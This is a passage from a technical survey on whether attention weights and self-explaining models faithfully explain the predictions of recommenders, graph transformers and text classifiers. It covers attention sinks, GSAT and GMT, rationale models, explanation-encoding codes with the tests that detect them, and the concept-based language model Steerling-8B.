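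Another test gave the recommender only the selected paths and measured the mean squared difference between its new and original scores. TMER, an earlier recommender, also uses attention to explain its recommendations.

| Dataset | Random paths | Attention | TMER | Altered vectors | Swapped nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| Car products | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
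| Toys and games | 0.337 | 0.263 | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| Films | 0.492 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |

For car products, the paths with the most attention preserved the score slightly worse than random paths did. For films, they preserved it far better than random paths, so the weights were informative in at least some cases. For musical instruments, the node-swapping method kept about 37 paths and attention kept 30, which gives node swapping an advantage. But the method that alters vectors also beat attention there with only 24 paths, so the number of paths can't fully explain why attention did worse.

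Both counterfactual methods run a separate search for each recommendation, with access to its score. The same condition produced hindsight bias in the star graphs, but the risk here is different. A search for a change that lowers the score may find an unusual vector that the recommender is sensitive to but that resembles no real path. Swapping real nodes reduces that risk.

Li and colleagues argue that attention favours general paths that occur often and give a customer little information. In one example, the normalised counterfactual weights for three paths were 0.190, 0.189 and 0.052, and the smallest was for a path through the broad category "Musical Instruments". The attention weights for the same paths were 0.028, 0.051 and 0.051, so the general path tied for the highest weight. A second example showed a similar preference, and KGAT's path through "English" fits the pattern, but nobody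 in these studies counted how often attention favours general paths.

A general path may be a faithful explanation even if it is a poor one for a customer. If a recommender ranks a guitar pedal highly mainly because the user buys musical instruments, a faithful explanation has to mention that category. In the example, the path's low counterfactual weight is better evidence against attention as an explanation than the fact that the path is uninteresting, because the low weight indicates that altering the path hardly changed the score.

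## Graph transformers

In a message-passing network, a heatmap of attention weights can only shade edges in the graph. A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, so it also computes weights for pairs of nodes with no edge between them. A typical molecule in ZINC, a dataset of small molecules, has 23 atoms and 25 bonds. A GAT computes 73 weights per head for it, two for each bond and one for each atom's attention to itself. Global attention computes 23 × 23 = 529 per head, 456 of them for pairs of atoms with no bond.

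A heatmap of these weights is therefore a proposed new graph, which needs its own check. A reader may take it as a claim about the data, such as that two distant atoms interact, or about the model, such as that one atom's vector strongly influenced another's. Researchers can test the first kind of claim against known interactions, but testing the second requires intervening on the model.

Researchers already present such graphs as explanations. *BiScale-GTR* (2026) scores the fragments of a molecule by attention rollout. *Heterogeneous Graph Alignment for Joint Reasoning and Interpretability* (Moslemi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only "supernodes", nodes whose weights on their neighbours add up to more than a threshold, and presents them as influential. But in each head a node's weights on itself and its neighbours sum to one, so this total is one minus the node's weight on itself.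 The rule therefore selects nodes that attend heavily to their neighbours, and these may not be the nodes that influence others.

### Attention graphs

El and colleagues compared four designs that differ in how far the weights depend on the graph:

- fixed weights on neighbours only, as in the graph convolutional network
- learned weights on neighbours only, as in GAT but with dot-product scores
- learned weights on all nodes, with a bias of 1 divided by the number of steps between the two nodes added to each score
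- learned weights on all nodes, with no bias

The models had one or two layers and one or two heads, and were trained on seven datasets. Cora and Citeseer are citation networks, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are networks of university web pages, and Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages. In the university and Wikipedia networks, linked pages mostly have different labels.

To get one attention graph per model, they averaged the heads and multiplied the layers' matrices, as in rollout but without the term for the residual connection. They then kept the largest weights, about as many as the input graph has edges, and used F1 to measure the overlap with the input graph. The table covers the models with two layers and two heads. The chance column gives the expected F1 of a random graph with the same number of edges.

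| Dataset | F1, chance | F1, no bias | F1, bias | Accuracy, no bias | Accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1% | 0.3% | 37.9% | 69% | 86% |
| Citeseer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 39.0% | 69% | 74% |
| Chameleon | 0.7% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 50% | 63% |
| Squirrel | 0.8% | 0.5% | 50.1% | 36% | 44% |
| Cornell | 0.9% | 1.0% | 49.0% | 70% | 62% |
| Texas | 1.0% | 3.0% | 47.1% | 77% | 75% |
| Wisconsin | 0.8% | 1.5% | 41.1% | 81% | 78% |

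Without the bias, F1 stayed below 4% on every dataset, regardless of the number of layers and heads. This is not very surprising, because nothing in that model's formula depends on the edges, so it could recover them only from words that linked pages share. The biased model's attention scores include the distances between nodes.

El and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy can have very different attention graphs. Nodes in the biased models attended mainly to themselves, while nearly all nodes in the unbiased models attended to the same few. El and colleagues call these few "reference nodes" and suggest that the unbiased model classifies a node by comparing it with them. However, accuracy was similar only on the three web-page networks, where the gaps of 2 to 8 points are within the variation between runs. The biased model was 13 points more accurate on Chameleon and 8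 points more accurate on Squirrel.

The strong self-attention may also be partly a product of the design. The bias favours a neighbour over the most distant node by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, but the average weight on a non-neighbour was at most 3% of the average weight within the neighbourhood, which includes the node itself. The rest of the gap may come from learned scores, or from how the program handles a node's distance to itself, since the formula divides by distance and that distance is zero.

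The result resembles Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights, since models with different attention perform similarly. But Jain and Wallace changed the weights inside one trained model and kept its prediction for each text. El and colleagues trained separate models with different designs, and only one of the two received any information about the graph. They also compared accuracy, not individual predictions. On Texas, models that are 75% and 77% accurate could disagree about as many as 48% of the pages. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, different weights in a separately trained model don't show that either attention graph is unfaithful. But the result does undermine using one model's attention graph to learn how the pages are related.

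*Less is More* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that most of the attention in global models goes to distant nodes, even in homophilous graphs where the useful nodes are close. Much of this is because distant nodes far outnumber close ones. A Cora paper has about four neighbours among 2,708 papers, so uniform attention would give its neighbours less than 0.2% of the total. In El and colleagues' unbiased models, the average weight on a non-neighbour was 0.55 to 1.28 times that on a neighbour, so the models had no strong preference for distant nodes.

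Xing and colleagues also doubled the attention scores between papers on the same topic. Accuracy on Cora rose from 55% to 82%, which suggests the weights affect the predictions. But the doubling uses the labels the model is supposed to predict, so part of the gain may come from leaking those labels to the model.

### Heads that disagree

Averaging attention weights across heads is risky if the heads attend to different nodes or differ in importance. In *DARTS-GT*, Chakraborty and Minary (2025) set the output of one head at a time to zero and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They found no reliable link between how prominent a head's heatmap looks and how much the head matters.

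Chakraborty and Minary's main example is a peptide with 209 nodes. In GraphGPS, a common design that combines message passing along the edges with attention over all pairs of nodes, removing the most important head raised the loss by 0.317. That head's heatmap was mostly dark, with attention concentrated on one node. Removing a head with a bright, even heatmap raised the loss by only 0.113. The reverse held in a plain graph transformer, where removing a head with widely spread attention raised the loss more (0.262) than removing one focused on a single node (0.188). Chakraborty and Minary chose this peptide to illustrate the mismatch between how a head's heatmap looks and how much the head matters, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The test also measures the importance of a whole head, not of the nodes it attends to.

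They then took the five most important heads for each graph and compared the 10% of nodes that received the most attention from each head. They measured agreement between two heads as the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. On peptides, the median agreement was between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the model, while random sets would score about 0.05. Averaging attention over such heads therefore combines patterns that have little in common.

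For GraphGPS on a dataset of smaller molecules, agreement was 0.11 with global attention and 0.57 when attention followed the bonds. The bonds may explain part of this gap, because an atom with many neighbours can receive attention from all of them in every head.

### Sinks depend on the scoring function

El and colleagues' reference nodes look like the attention sinks of language models. Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, argue that graphs have no natural sink, because no node has a special role like the first token's. They add a learned gate that can shrink a head's output when no node is relevant. A heatmap of the attention weights would not show this shrinking.

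Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, measured how often sinks form, using Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 of the attention. In a molecule with 23 atoms, this is about seven times what each atom would get if attention were spread equally. For each molecule, Bismuth found the largest share of heads in a layer that have the same node as a sink. The sink rate is this share averaged over molecules, reported for the layer where the average is highest.

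On ZINC, the sink rate was 0.09 for GRIT, a leading graph transformer without message passing, and 0.42 for GraphGPS. Small language models had sink rates of 0.95 to 1.00 on 23-token texts. GraphGPS therefore develops attention sinks on molecules even though molecules have no first token.

The two models differ in how they score a pair of nodes. GraphGPS uses the dot product of query and key, while GRIT uses

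s_ij = aᵀ min(5, ReLU(r((q_i + k_j) ⊙ w_ij) + b_ij)), with r(x) = sign(x)√|x|

Here q_i is the query and k_j the key, ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vectors w_ij and b_ij come from a learned description of the pair of atoms, which starts from the probabilities that a random walk along the bonds leads from one atom to the other. When Bismuth replaced only this score with a dot product and retrained the model, the sink rate rose from 0.09 to 0.68.

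The new model was also much less accurate, with an average error of 0.373 instead of 0.064, so the sinks could have been a symptom of poor training. To check this, Bismuth removed all bond information from GRIT and trained it with each scoring function. The errors were then nearly equal, at 0.542 and 0.543, but the sink rate was still 0.21 with GRIT's score and 0.53 with the dot product. Removing message passing from GraphGPS did not reduce its sink rate either.

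The likely reason is that the two scores respond differently to long vectors. A dot product grows in proportion to the key's length, so a node with a long enough vector can receive most of the attention. In nine of GRIT's ten layers, at least 96% of the components inside the score are already at 0 or 5, where a longer vector changes little. When Bismuth doubled the input vector of one random atom, that atom became a sink in up to 38.8% of heads in the dot-product version of GRIT but in at most 0.2% in the original.

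### Three limits on received attention

Bismuth also proved three upper bounds on the attention that a node can receive, to test whether the graph itself prevents sinks.

The symmetry bound applies to nodes that the model cannot distinguish. In a ring of eight identical atoms with identical bonds, rotating the ring changes nothing, so each atom must receive exactly one eighth of the attention, whatever the model has learned. In general, a node in a group of m interchangeable nodes can receive at most 1/m of the attention. On rings of 8 to 24 atoms, even the dot-product models that form many sinks on molecules spread their attention evenly.

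The exception was a transformer that put 99.9% of its attention on one atom. Its position encodings have arbitrary signs, which make identical atoms look different. A heatmap of its attention would highlight one of several identical atoms for no chemical reason.

By the locality bound, a node can't receive much of the whole graph's attention if nodes mostly attend to their surroundings. In one layer of a GAT, a Cora paper with four neighbours can receive at most 5/2,708 of the attention, or about 0.2%.

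The third bound concerns the scores. The softmax can concentrate attention on one node only if the scores are far enough apart. With n nodes and a largest gap of Δ between the scores from any one node, no node can receive more than

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

For 23 atoms, a share of 0.3 requires a gap of at least 2.24.

On real molecules, symmetry and locality ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads, because most atoms are distinguishable and most attention goes beyond direct neighbours. GRIT's cap of 5 limits the gap between scores, but not enough to prevent sinks, and removing it raised the sink rate only to 0.11. The graph therefore rarely prevents sinks in either model on molecules, and whether they form depends mainly on the scoring function.

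### Removing the most-attended atom

To test whether the most-attended atom matters to the predictions, Bismuth removed all attention to it in every layer and measured the error, then did the same for a random atom. The ablation ratio is the first error divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the most-attended atom is no more important than a random one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. For the last column, Bismuth rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one.

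| Model | Sink rate | Ablation ratio | Ratio after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.090 ± 0.028 | 2.06 ± 0.79 | 1.35 ± 0.62 |
| GRIT with dot product | 0.680 ± 0.098 | 1.22 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.46 |
| GraphGPS | 0.415 ± 0.194 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| GraphGPS without message passing | 0.507 ± 0.159 | 1.11 ± 0.09 | 2.03 ± 2.08 |
| GRIT without bond information | 0.214 ± 0.143 | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.17 |
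| The same with dot product | 0.532 ± 0.061 | 1.15 ± 0.12 | 1.14 ± 0.11 |

GRIT and GraphGPS are about equally accurate on these molecules, but the atom with the most attention, the darkest on a heatmap, is especially important to the prediction only in GRIT. There, removing attention to it leads to about twice the error of removing attention to a random atom. In GraphGPS, removing attention to it leads to no more error than removing attention to a random atom, although it receives about seven times the attention it would if all atoms received equal shares. Whether high attention marks an important node therefore seems to depend on the scoring function, which a heatmap doesn't show.

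The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about sinks. After rescaling, GRIT's interval runs from 0.73 to 1.97, which includes 1. Without rescaling, removing the most-attended atom also removes more of the total weight than removing a random one, which may cause part of the damage. GraphGPS can still pass information about the removed atom along that atom's bonds. The ratios are almost the same in the two models without bond information, which differ in scoring but not in accuracy.

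The study covers only molecules and only one model with a gated score like GRIT's, and its ablations use only ten-layer models. Each result comes from three training runs, or five for GraphGPS. Still, El and colleagues' unbiased models combine dot-product scores with distinguishable nodes, the conditions under which Bismuth found sinks. The reference nodes in those models may be sinks that the predictions hardly depend on. Removing the attention to these nodes would test this.

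### Massive activations on edges

Some graph transformers also keep a vector for every edge and update it in each attention layer. In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (2024) looked for extreme values in these vectors. As a guide, they used an earlier definition from language models, which requires a value to be at least 1,000 times the layer's median. They found such values in three designs (GraphTransformer, GraphiT and SAN) after training but not before. In GraphTransformer on ZINC, the largest values often exceeded 10,000 times the median.

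On ZINC, the massive activations appeared on single and double bonds but never on triple bonds, which make up only 0.26% of the edges. Bini and colleagues consider triple bonds the most informative because they are rare, and conclude that the model places massive activations on less informative edges. If so, an edge with massive activations would be a poor candidate for an explanation.

To separate how informative a bond is from how common it is, Bini and colleagues added a dummy node with edges to and from every atom and retrained the model. The massive activations moved to these chemically meaningless edges. But the dummy edges are also common (a molecule of 23 atoms has 46 of them), so frequency could still explain the pattern. They did not remove edges to see which ones the predictions depend on.

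They also reduced the massive activations by adding learned bias terms to the attention. They describe the effect on performance as small, but the test loss on ZINC rose in all three designs, and in GraphiT it rose from 0.13 to 0.31.

### Recovering known interactions

Artificial data with known relationships can show whether attention maps recover them. In *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) studied models that treat each feature, or column, of a table as a node in a graph. They generated tables with ten features from known graphs, where an edge means that two features remain dependent given all the others. Some tables followed a joint normal distribution, and others used nonlinear functions. The models had to predict one feature from the other nine.

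FT-Transformer, which applies self-attention to the features, was tested alongside three models that learn a graph more explicitly. Its attention maps were averaged over test rows, heads and layers. All four models had an AUROC of about 0.5 for telling true edges from missing ones, no better than guessing, and training on as many as 100,000 rows did not help. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to recover such graphs, had an AUROC close to 1 on the normally distributed data.

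The features did interact, so the attention map does not usefully describe the data, though it may still describe the model accurately. The models were trained only to predict one feature, and only nine of the 45 possible pairs include it, so training did little to make them represent the other interactions. Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over heads and layers may hide some signals. When they allowed only the true edges, predictions improved for three of the four models, mainly with scarce training data.

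Attention can also reflect real relationships without adding information beyond simpler measures. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in 30 million cells. Biologists have used its attention between genes as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov tested whether the weights predict which genes change when an experiment suppresses another gene. In one cell line, attention had an AUROC of 0.704, and plain correlation between genes had 0.703. The variance of each gene's activity, which contains no information about pairs, had 0.881. In retinal cells, attention did better than correlation (0.748 against 0.658), but variance scored higher than both, at 0.866.

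Kendiukhov also removed attention heads from the model. Removing the 50 heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation left the AUROC at 0.701, not significantly lower, while removing 20 random heads reduced it slightly but significantly, to 0.697. These predictions therefore did not depend on the heads that best matched known regulation.

*Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations* (Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues, 2026) also compares ways to detect the mistakes of a small transformer that reverses sequences. A graph network given the attention weights as edges had an AUROC of 0.559, while a simple classifier given the transformer's hidden states reached 0.686.

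## Models built so that their attention is the explanation

Developers can change a model so that nothing outside the explanation can affect its prediction, instead of asking whether attention explains the model as it is. Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, who were on opposite sides of the 2019 dispute, proposed such a model together in 2020. Their model builds on an idea from before the dispute.

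### Selecting words before the prediction

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text model into two networks. A generator gives every word a probability of selection and draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (discard) for each. An encoder then predicts from the kept words alone, which form the rationale. Both networks train together to minimise the expected value of

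‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where x is the text, z the string of zeros and ones, and y the correct rating. The second term penalises long rationales, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words.

They tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. About 1,000 reviews had labels showing which sentences discuss which aspect. The table shows how many of the selected words were in sentences about the right aspect when each method selected about the same share of the text.

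| Aspect | Share of words selected | Attention | Rationale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 80.6% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| Palate | 7% | 65.3% | 80.2% |

These figures measure agreement with human labels, so they are evidence of plausibility. Ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, so a model could sensibly use words about taste to predict the rating for smell. The argument for faithfulness comes from the design, because the encoder receives only the selected words.

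Training the two networks together is difficult, because the selection is all or nothing and the gradient has to be estimated from random draws. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided this with a method called FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts and score each word, for example by the attention it receives from the classification token in the second-to-last layer.
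2. Keep the words with the highest scores, or the unbroken span with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept words only.

The scores in step 1 don't have to explain the first classifier. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the last classifier, which receives only the selected words. This restriction doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In a later test on Yelp reviews, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports an F1 of 97.1 using only words chosen by DeepLIFT, compared with 96.9 using the full text. A scaled form of attention selected words about as well, but other scoring methods did worse.

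### What the selection can reveal

A discarded word can't reach the classifier, but it can affect which words the selector keeps, because the selector processes the whole text. The selection itself could therefore reveal the answer, like the borrowed weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test. For example, the selector could keep only a full stop from every positive review and only a comma from every negative one. The explanation would then omit the words that determined the prediction, such as "awful" and "superb". The rationale would be faithful to the classifier but not to the whole system.

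Even a short rationale can contain such a code. Sentences in the SST film reviews average 17 tokens, so a rationale that keeps 20% of the tokens has about three. There are 680 ways to choose three tokens from 17, and the code requires only two signals, one for each class.

The risk is greater when the two networks train together, because the generator's training then rewards any code that helps the encoder. In FRESH, the first classifier gets no feedback from the last one, so its training doesn't reward such a code. Its attention could still reveal the label by accident. An auditor can check for this by changing the discarded words and rerunning both the selector and the classifier. If replacing "awful" with "superb" outside the rationale reverses the prediction, the rationale left out a word that affected the prediction.

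### Sparse weights and distinct hidden states

A less drastic change is to keep ordinary attention but make most weights exactly zero. One function that does this, sparsemax, replaces the softmax with

α_t = max(0, s_t − τ), with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one

In "what a waste", the scores are 1, 0 and 2, so τ is 1 and the weights are 0, 0 and 1. If each hidden state depended only on its own word, deleting "what" or "a" would change nothing. But in a recurrent network or a transformer, each hidden state also carries information from other words, so a word can still affect the output when its own hidden state gets zero weight. This fits the mixed results of Meister and colleagues, whose sparse weights agreed less closely with gradients for a transformer on IMDB but more closely for a recurrent model on SST.

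Mohankumar and colleagues changed the hidden states instead. They penalized conicity, a measure of how similar a text's hidden states are to each other, which made predictions depend more on the attention weights with little loss of accuracy. But the penalty doesn't ensure that each state represents the word at its position. Conicity doesn't depend on the order of the states, so the penalty would be the same for a network in which each state represented the following word.

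### GSAT: dropping edges at random

Graph researchers have mostly followed the approach of selecting first and predicting second. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, cited the dispute about text as a reason not to rely on ordinary attention. Their model, GSAT, classifies whole graphs in four steps:

1. A message-passing network computes a vector for every node.
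2. For each edge, a small network turns the vectors of the two nodes into a keep-probability p between 0 and 1.
3. During training, the model keeps each edge with probability p and drops it otherwise.
4. The same message-passing network, with a different last layer, predicts the label from the remaining graph.

Keep-probabilities are not attention weights in the strict sense, because they need not sum to one. Two useful edges therefore don't have to compete. The training loss is

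L = −ln P(y | remaining graph) + β Σ_e [p_e ln(p_e / r) + (1 − p_e) ln((1 − p_e) / (1 − r))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty and r, the prior, is usually 0.7. The penalty comes from an upper bound on how much information the remaining graph carries about the original. For one edge with r = 0.7, it is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. An edge that doesn't help the prediction should therefore settle near 0.7.

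For a useful edge, p should move towards 1. Suppose the label depends on whether a graph contains a "house" of six edges. With p = 0.7 for each, all six survive in only 12% of draws, and the classifier often fails to detect the house. With p = 0.99, they survive in 94%. The improvement in prediction can outweigh the penalty for these six edges, but moving p away from 0.7 for the other edges doesn't improve prediction. Miao and colleagues then rank the edges by p to explain the prediction.

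GSAT still includes the edges it ranks low in about 70% of draws. If ten low-ranked edges each carry the same evidence, the chance that a draw omits all ten is about six in a million. The classifier can therefore rely on that evidence without raising any of the ten probabilities, so redundant evidence may not show up in the explanation.

#### Recovering the relevant edges

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on graphs whose relevant edges are known. BA-2Motifs attaches a house-shaped motif or a five-node ring to a random graph. Mutag labels molecules by whether they cause mutations, and the relevant bonds are those of two chemical groups. MNIST-75sp turns handwritten digits into graphs of image patches. In Spurious-Motif, one of three shapes determines the label, but the rest of the graph also matches the label in 90% of the training graphs. The test graphs don't have this pattern. DIR, an earlier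 self-explaining model, keeps a fixed share of each graph. The table gives the AUROC for ranking relevant edges above the others.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| DIR | 0.828 | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.491 |
| GSAT | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.720 |
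| GSAT, starting from a trained model | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.836 |

GSAT leads by a large margin on the first three datasets, partly because Miao and colleagues applied the rival methods to a newly trained model in every run. PGExplainer reached 0.873 on Mutag with a selected model in its original paper, which is still well below GSAT. The Spurious-Motif results are weaker evidence about explanation, because GSAT classified only 44% of those test graphs correctly, and guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

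The randomness contributes to the result. On Spurious-Motif, using p directly as an edge weight, without random draws, lowered the AUROC from 0.720 to 0.553, and removing the penalty lowered it to 0.663. With a more powerful base network, the AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.802 without random draws and to 0.805 without the penalty.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the relevant subgraph is an optimal choice under their information objective if the subgraph and the label determine each other, apart from noise. Handwritten digits don't meet this condition, because a "7" can have many shapes. The proof doesn't show that the relevant subgraph is the only optimal choice.

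### One weighted graph in place of many samples

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, object to how models such as GSAT use their keep-probabilities. If p is the probability of keeping an edge, the prediction should be the average over all possible subgraphs S:

F(p) = Σ_S f(S) Π_{e in S} p_e Π_{e not in S} (1 − p_e)

where f is the classifier. A molecule with 25 bonds has more than 33 million such subgraphs, so these models run the classifier once on the full graph and use the probabilities as edge weights. The two results agree if f is linear in the edges. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut already fails for a message-passing network with two or more layers, even one without any nonlinear functions.

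For example, information that passes from a node to its neighbour and back crosses the same edge twice. If the edge is present in 70% of samples, this path contributes 0.7 of its full value on average. In the weighted graph, the edge's weight of 0.7 applies at each crossing, so the path contributes only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probabilities therefore no longer describe how the classifier uses the edges.

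To measure the consequences, Chen and colleagues replaced the learned edge weights with random ones and recorded the total variation distance between the old and new predictions. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as predictions averaged over sampled subgraphs. Chen and colleagues regard this low sensitivity as unfaithfulness. As with Jain and Wallace's shuffling, a small change suggests that the weights hardly mattered, but a large change wouldn't show that the highest weights are on the right edges.

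Their remedy, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin applies the weights in only one layer, which restores linearity in the simplest networks. GMT-sam averages the predictions for many sampled subgraphs, then trains a new classifier while keeping the edge selector fixed. On MNIST-75sp, the AUROC for identifying relevant edges was 0.805 for GSAT in their runs, 0.830 for GMT-lin and 0.865 for GMT-sam. On Spurious-Motif, the AUROCs were 0.653, 0.806 and 0.735 in the same order.

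On Spurious-Motif, though, GSAT had already reached 0.836 in Miao and colleagues' experiments when it started from a trained model, so the better approximation is not the only way to get such a gain. GMT-sam also raised accuracy on that dataset from 45% to 56%, but accuracy was 47% before the new classifier was trained, so about 9 of the 11 points came from the retraining.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

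The punctuation code described above has an exact counterpart in graphs. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) built graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled by whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are uninformative about the label. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the label from the colour of the highlighted node, even though the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

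Azzolin and colleagues prove that explanations of this kind can achieve the lowest possible loss in five self-explaining designs, including GSAT and GMT-lin. The proof requires, for each class, an uninformative node that appears in every graph, and a selector that makes all-or-nothing choices. GSAT's penalty may favor such explanations. In a version that scores nodes, the penalty is 0.36 for marking one node as certain and 2.14 for marking six relevant nodes.

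A developer can also produce such explanations on purpose, much as Pruthi and colleagues did with attention. Azzolin and colleagues added a loss term that rewards high scores on chosen uninformative nodes. With this term, GSAT learned to highlight only punctuation in sentences from film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.6%. On molecules, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6%.

#### Tests that miss the code

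Common faithfulness tests often accept these explanations. For example, the selector highlights the green node in a graph with five red and three blue nodes. One standard test deletes everything except the green node and runs the model again. With no red or blue nodes left, blue doesn't outnumber red, so the selector picks green again and the explanation passes. Deleting only three of the red nodes exposes the code, because blue then outnumbers red three to two and the prediction changes even though the green node is still there.

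Azzolin and colleagues turned this into the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph and checks whether the prediction changes. For the GSAT models they had manipulated on the coloured graphs, EST rejected 49% of the explanations after trying up to 50 altered graphs for each. A test that deleted everything outside the explanation rejected only 12%.

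They then trained models without any manipulation, but with settings that favour short explanations. SMGNN is another self-explaining network.

| Model and data | Accuracy | What the explanations highlight | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 87% |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4% |
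| DIR, film reviews | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 50% |
| GSAT, molecules | 80.6% | Single atoms that say little about the class | 65% |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | The digit | 2% |
| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0% | The whole text | 0% |

Codes can therefore arise unintentionally, but they are not inevitable. The same design can give good explanations on one dataset and useless ones on another. The last row also shows a weakness of EST, which always passes an explanation that includes the whole text because nothing remains to add back. EST can also reject a faithful explanation when an altered graph is too unlike the training data.

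Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that models trained with different random seeds give inconsistent explanations. They traced this to weak limits on explanation length, which let irrelevant parts in. Strong limits can encourage a code, however, so developers face a trade-off. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that the usual training objectives don't reward faithfulness. They add a fine-tuning step that rewards consistent explanations, and report better scores on several measures without changing the model's design. But consistency alone can't rule out a code, because a selector that always highlights the green node for the same answer is consistent too.

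Even a subgraph that contains the evidence can leave the model's rule unclear. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls many of these explanations trivial, because they identify only a subgraph that leads to the same prediction. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has any edge, and another whether every node has one. A single edge with its two nodes is enough for both to output yes, so the two classifiers could give the same explanation for different rules. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that explanations can score well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another, so one good score is not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful.

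### A language model with built-in concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built interpretability into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Because the model learns by filling in masked tokens, it can score input tokens by the effect of masking them while still working with the kind of input it saw in training.

Guide Labs inserted a module between the transformer and the output layer that represents the final hidden vector as a sum of directions. Many of these directions correspond to concepts with understandable names, and the rest of the sum holds whatever the named concepts miss. The raw score for each possible next token is the product of the hidden vector and that token's output vector, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus a remainder. The product of weight and gradient in the recurrent classifier splits a prediction among tokens in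 the same way. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes. To obtain the concepts, Guide Labs built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts.

The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored on average within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models trained with varying amounts of computation, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied more on the concepts for their output.

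The exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer computes how strongly each concept is active, so the sum can show that a concept raised a token's score without showing why the concept was active. A concept's strength might also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, as the green node did. Azzolin and colleagues point to similar failures in concept bottleneck models, which Steerling-8B extends. Steerling-8B still uses attention to mix tokens, but its explanations use masked tokens, concepts and related training data instead of attention weights.
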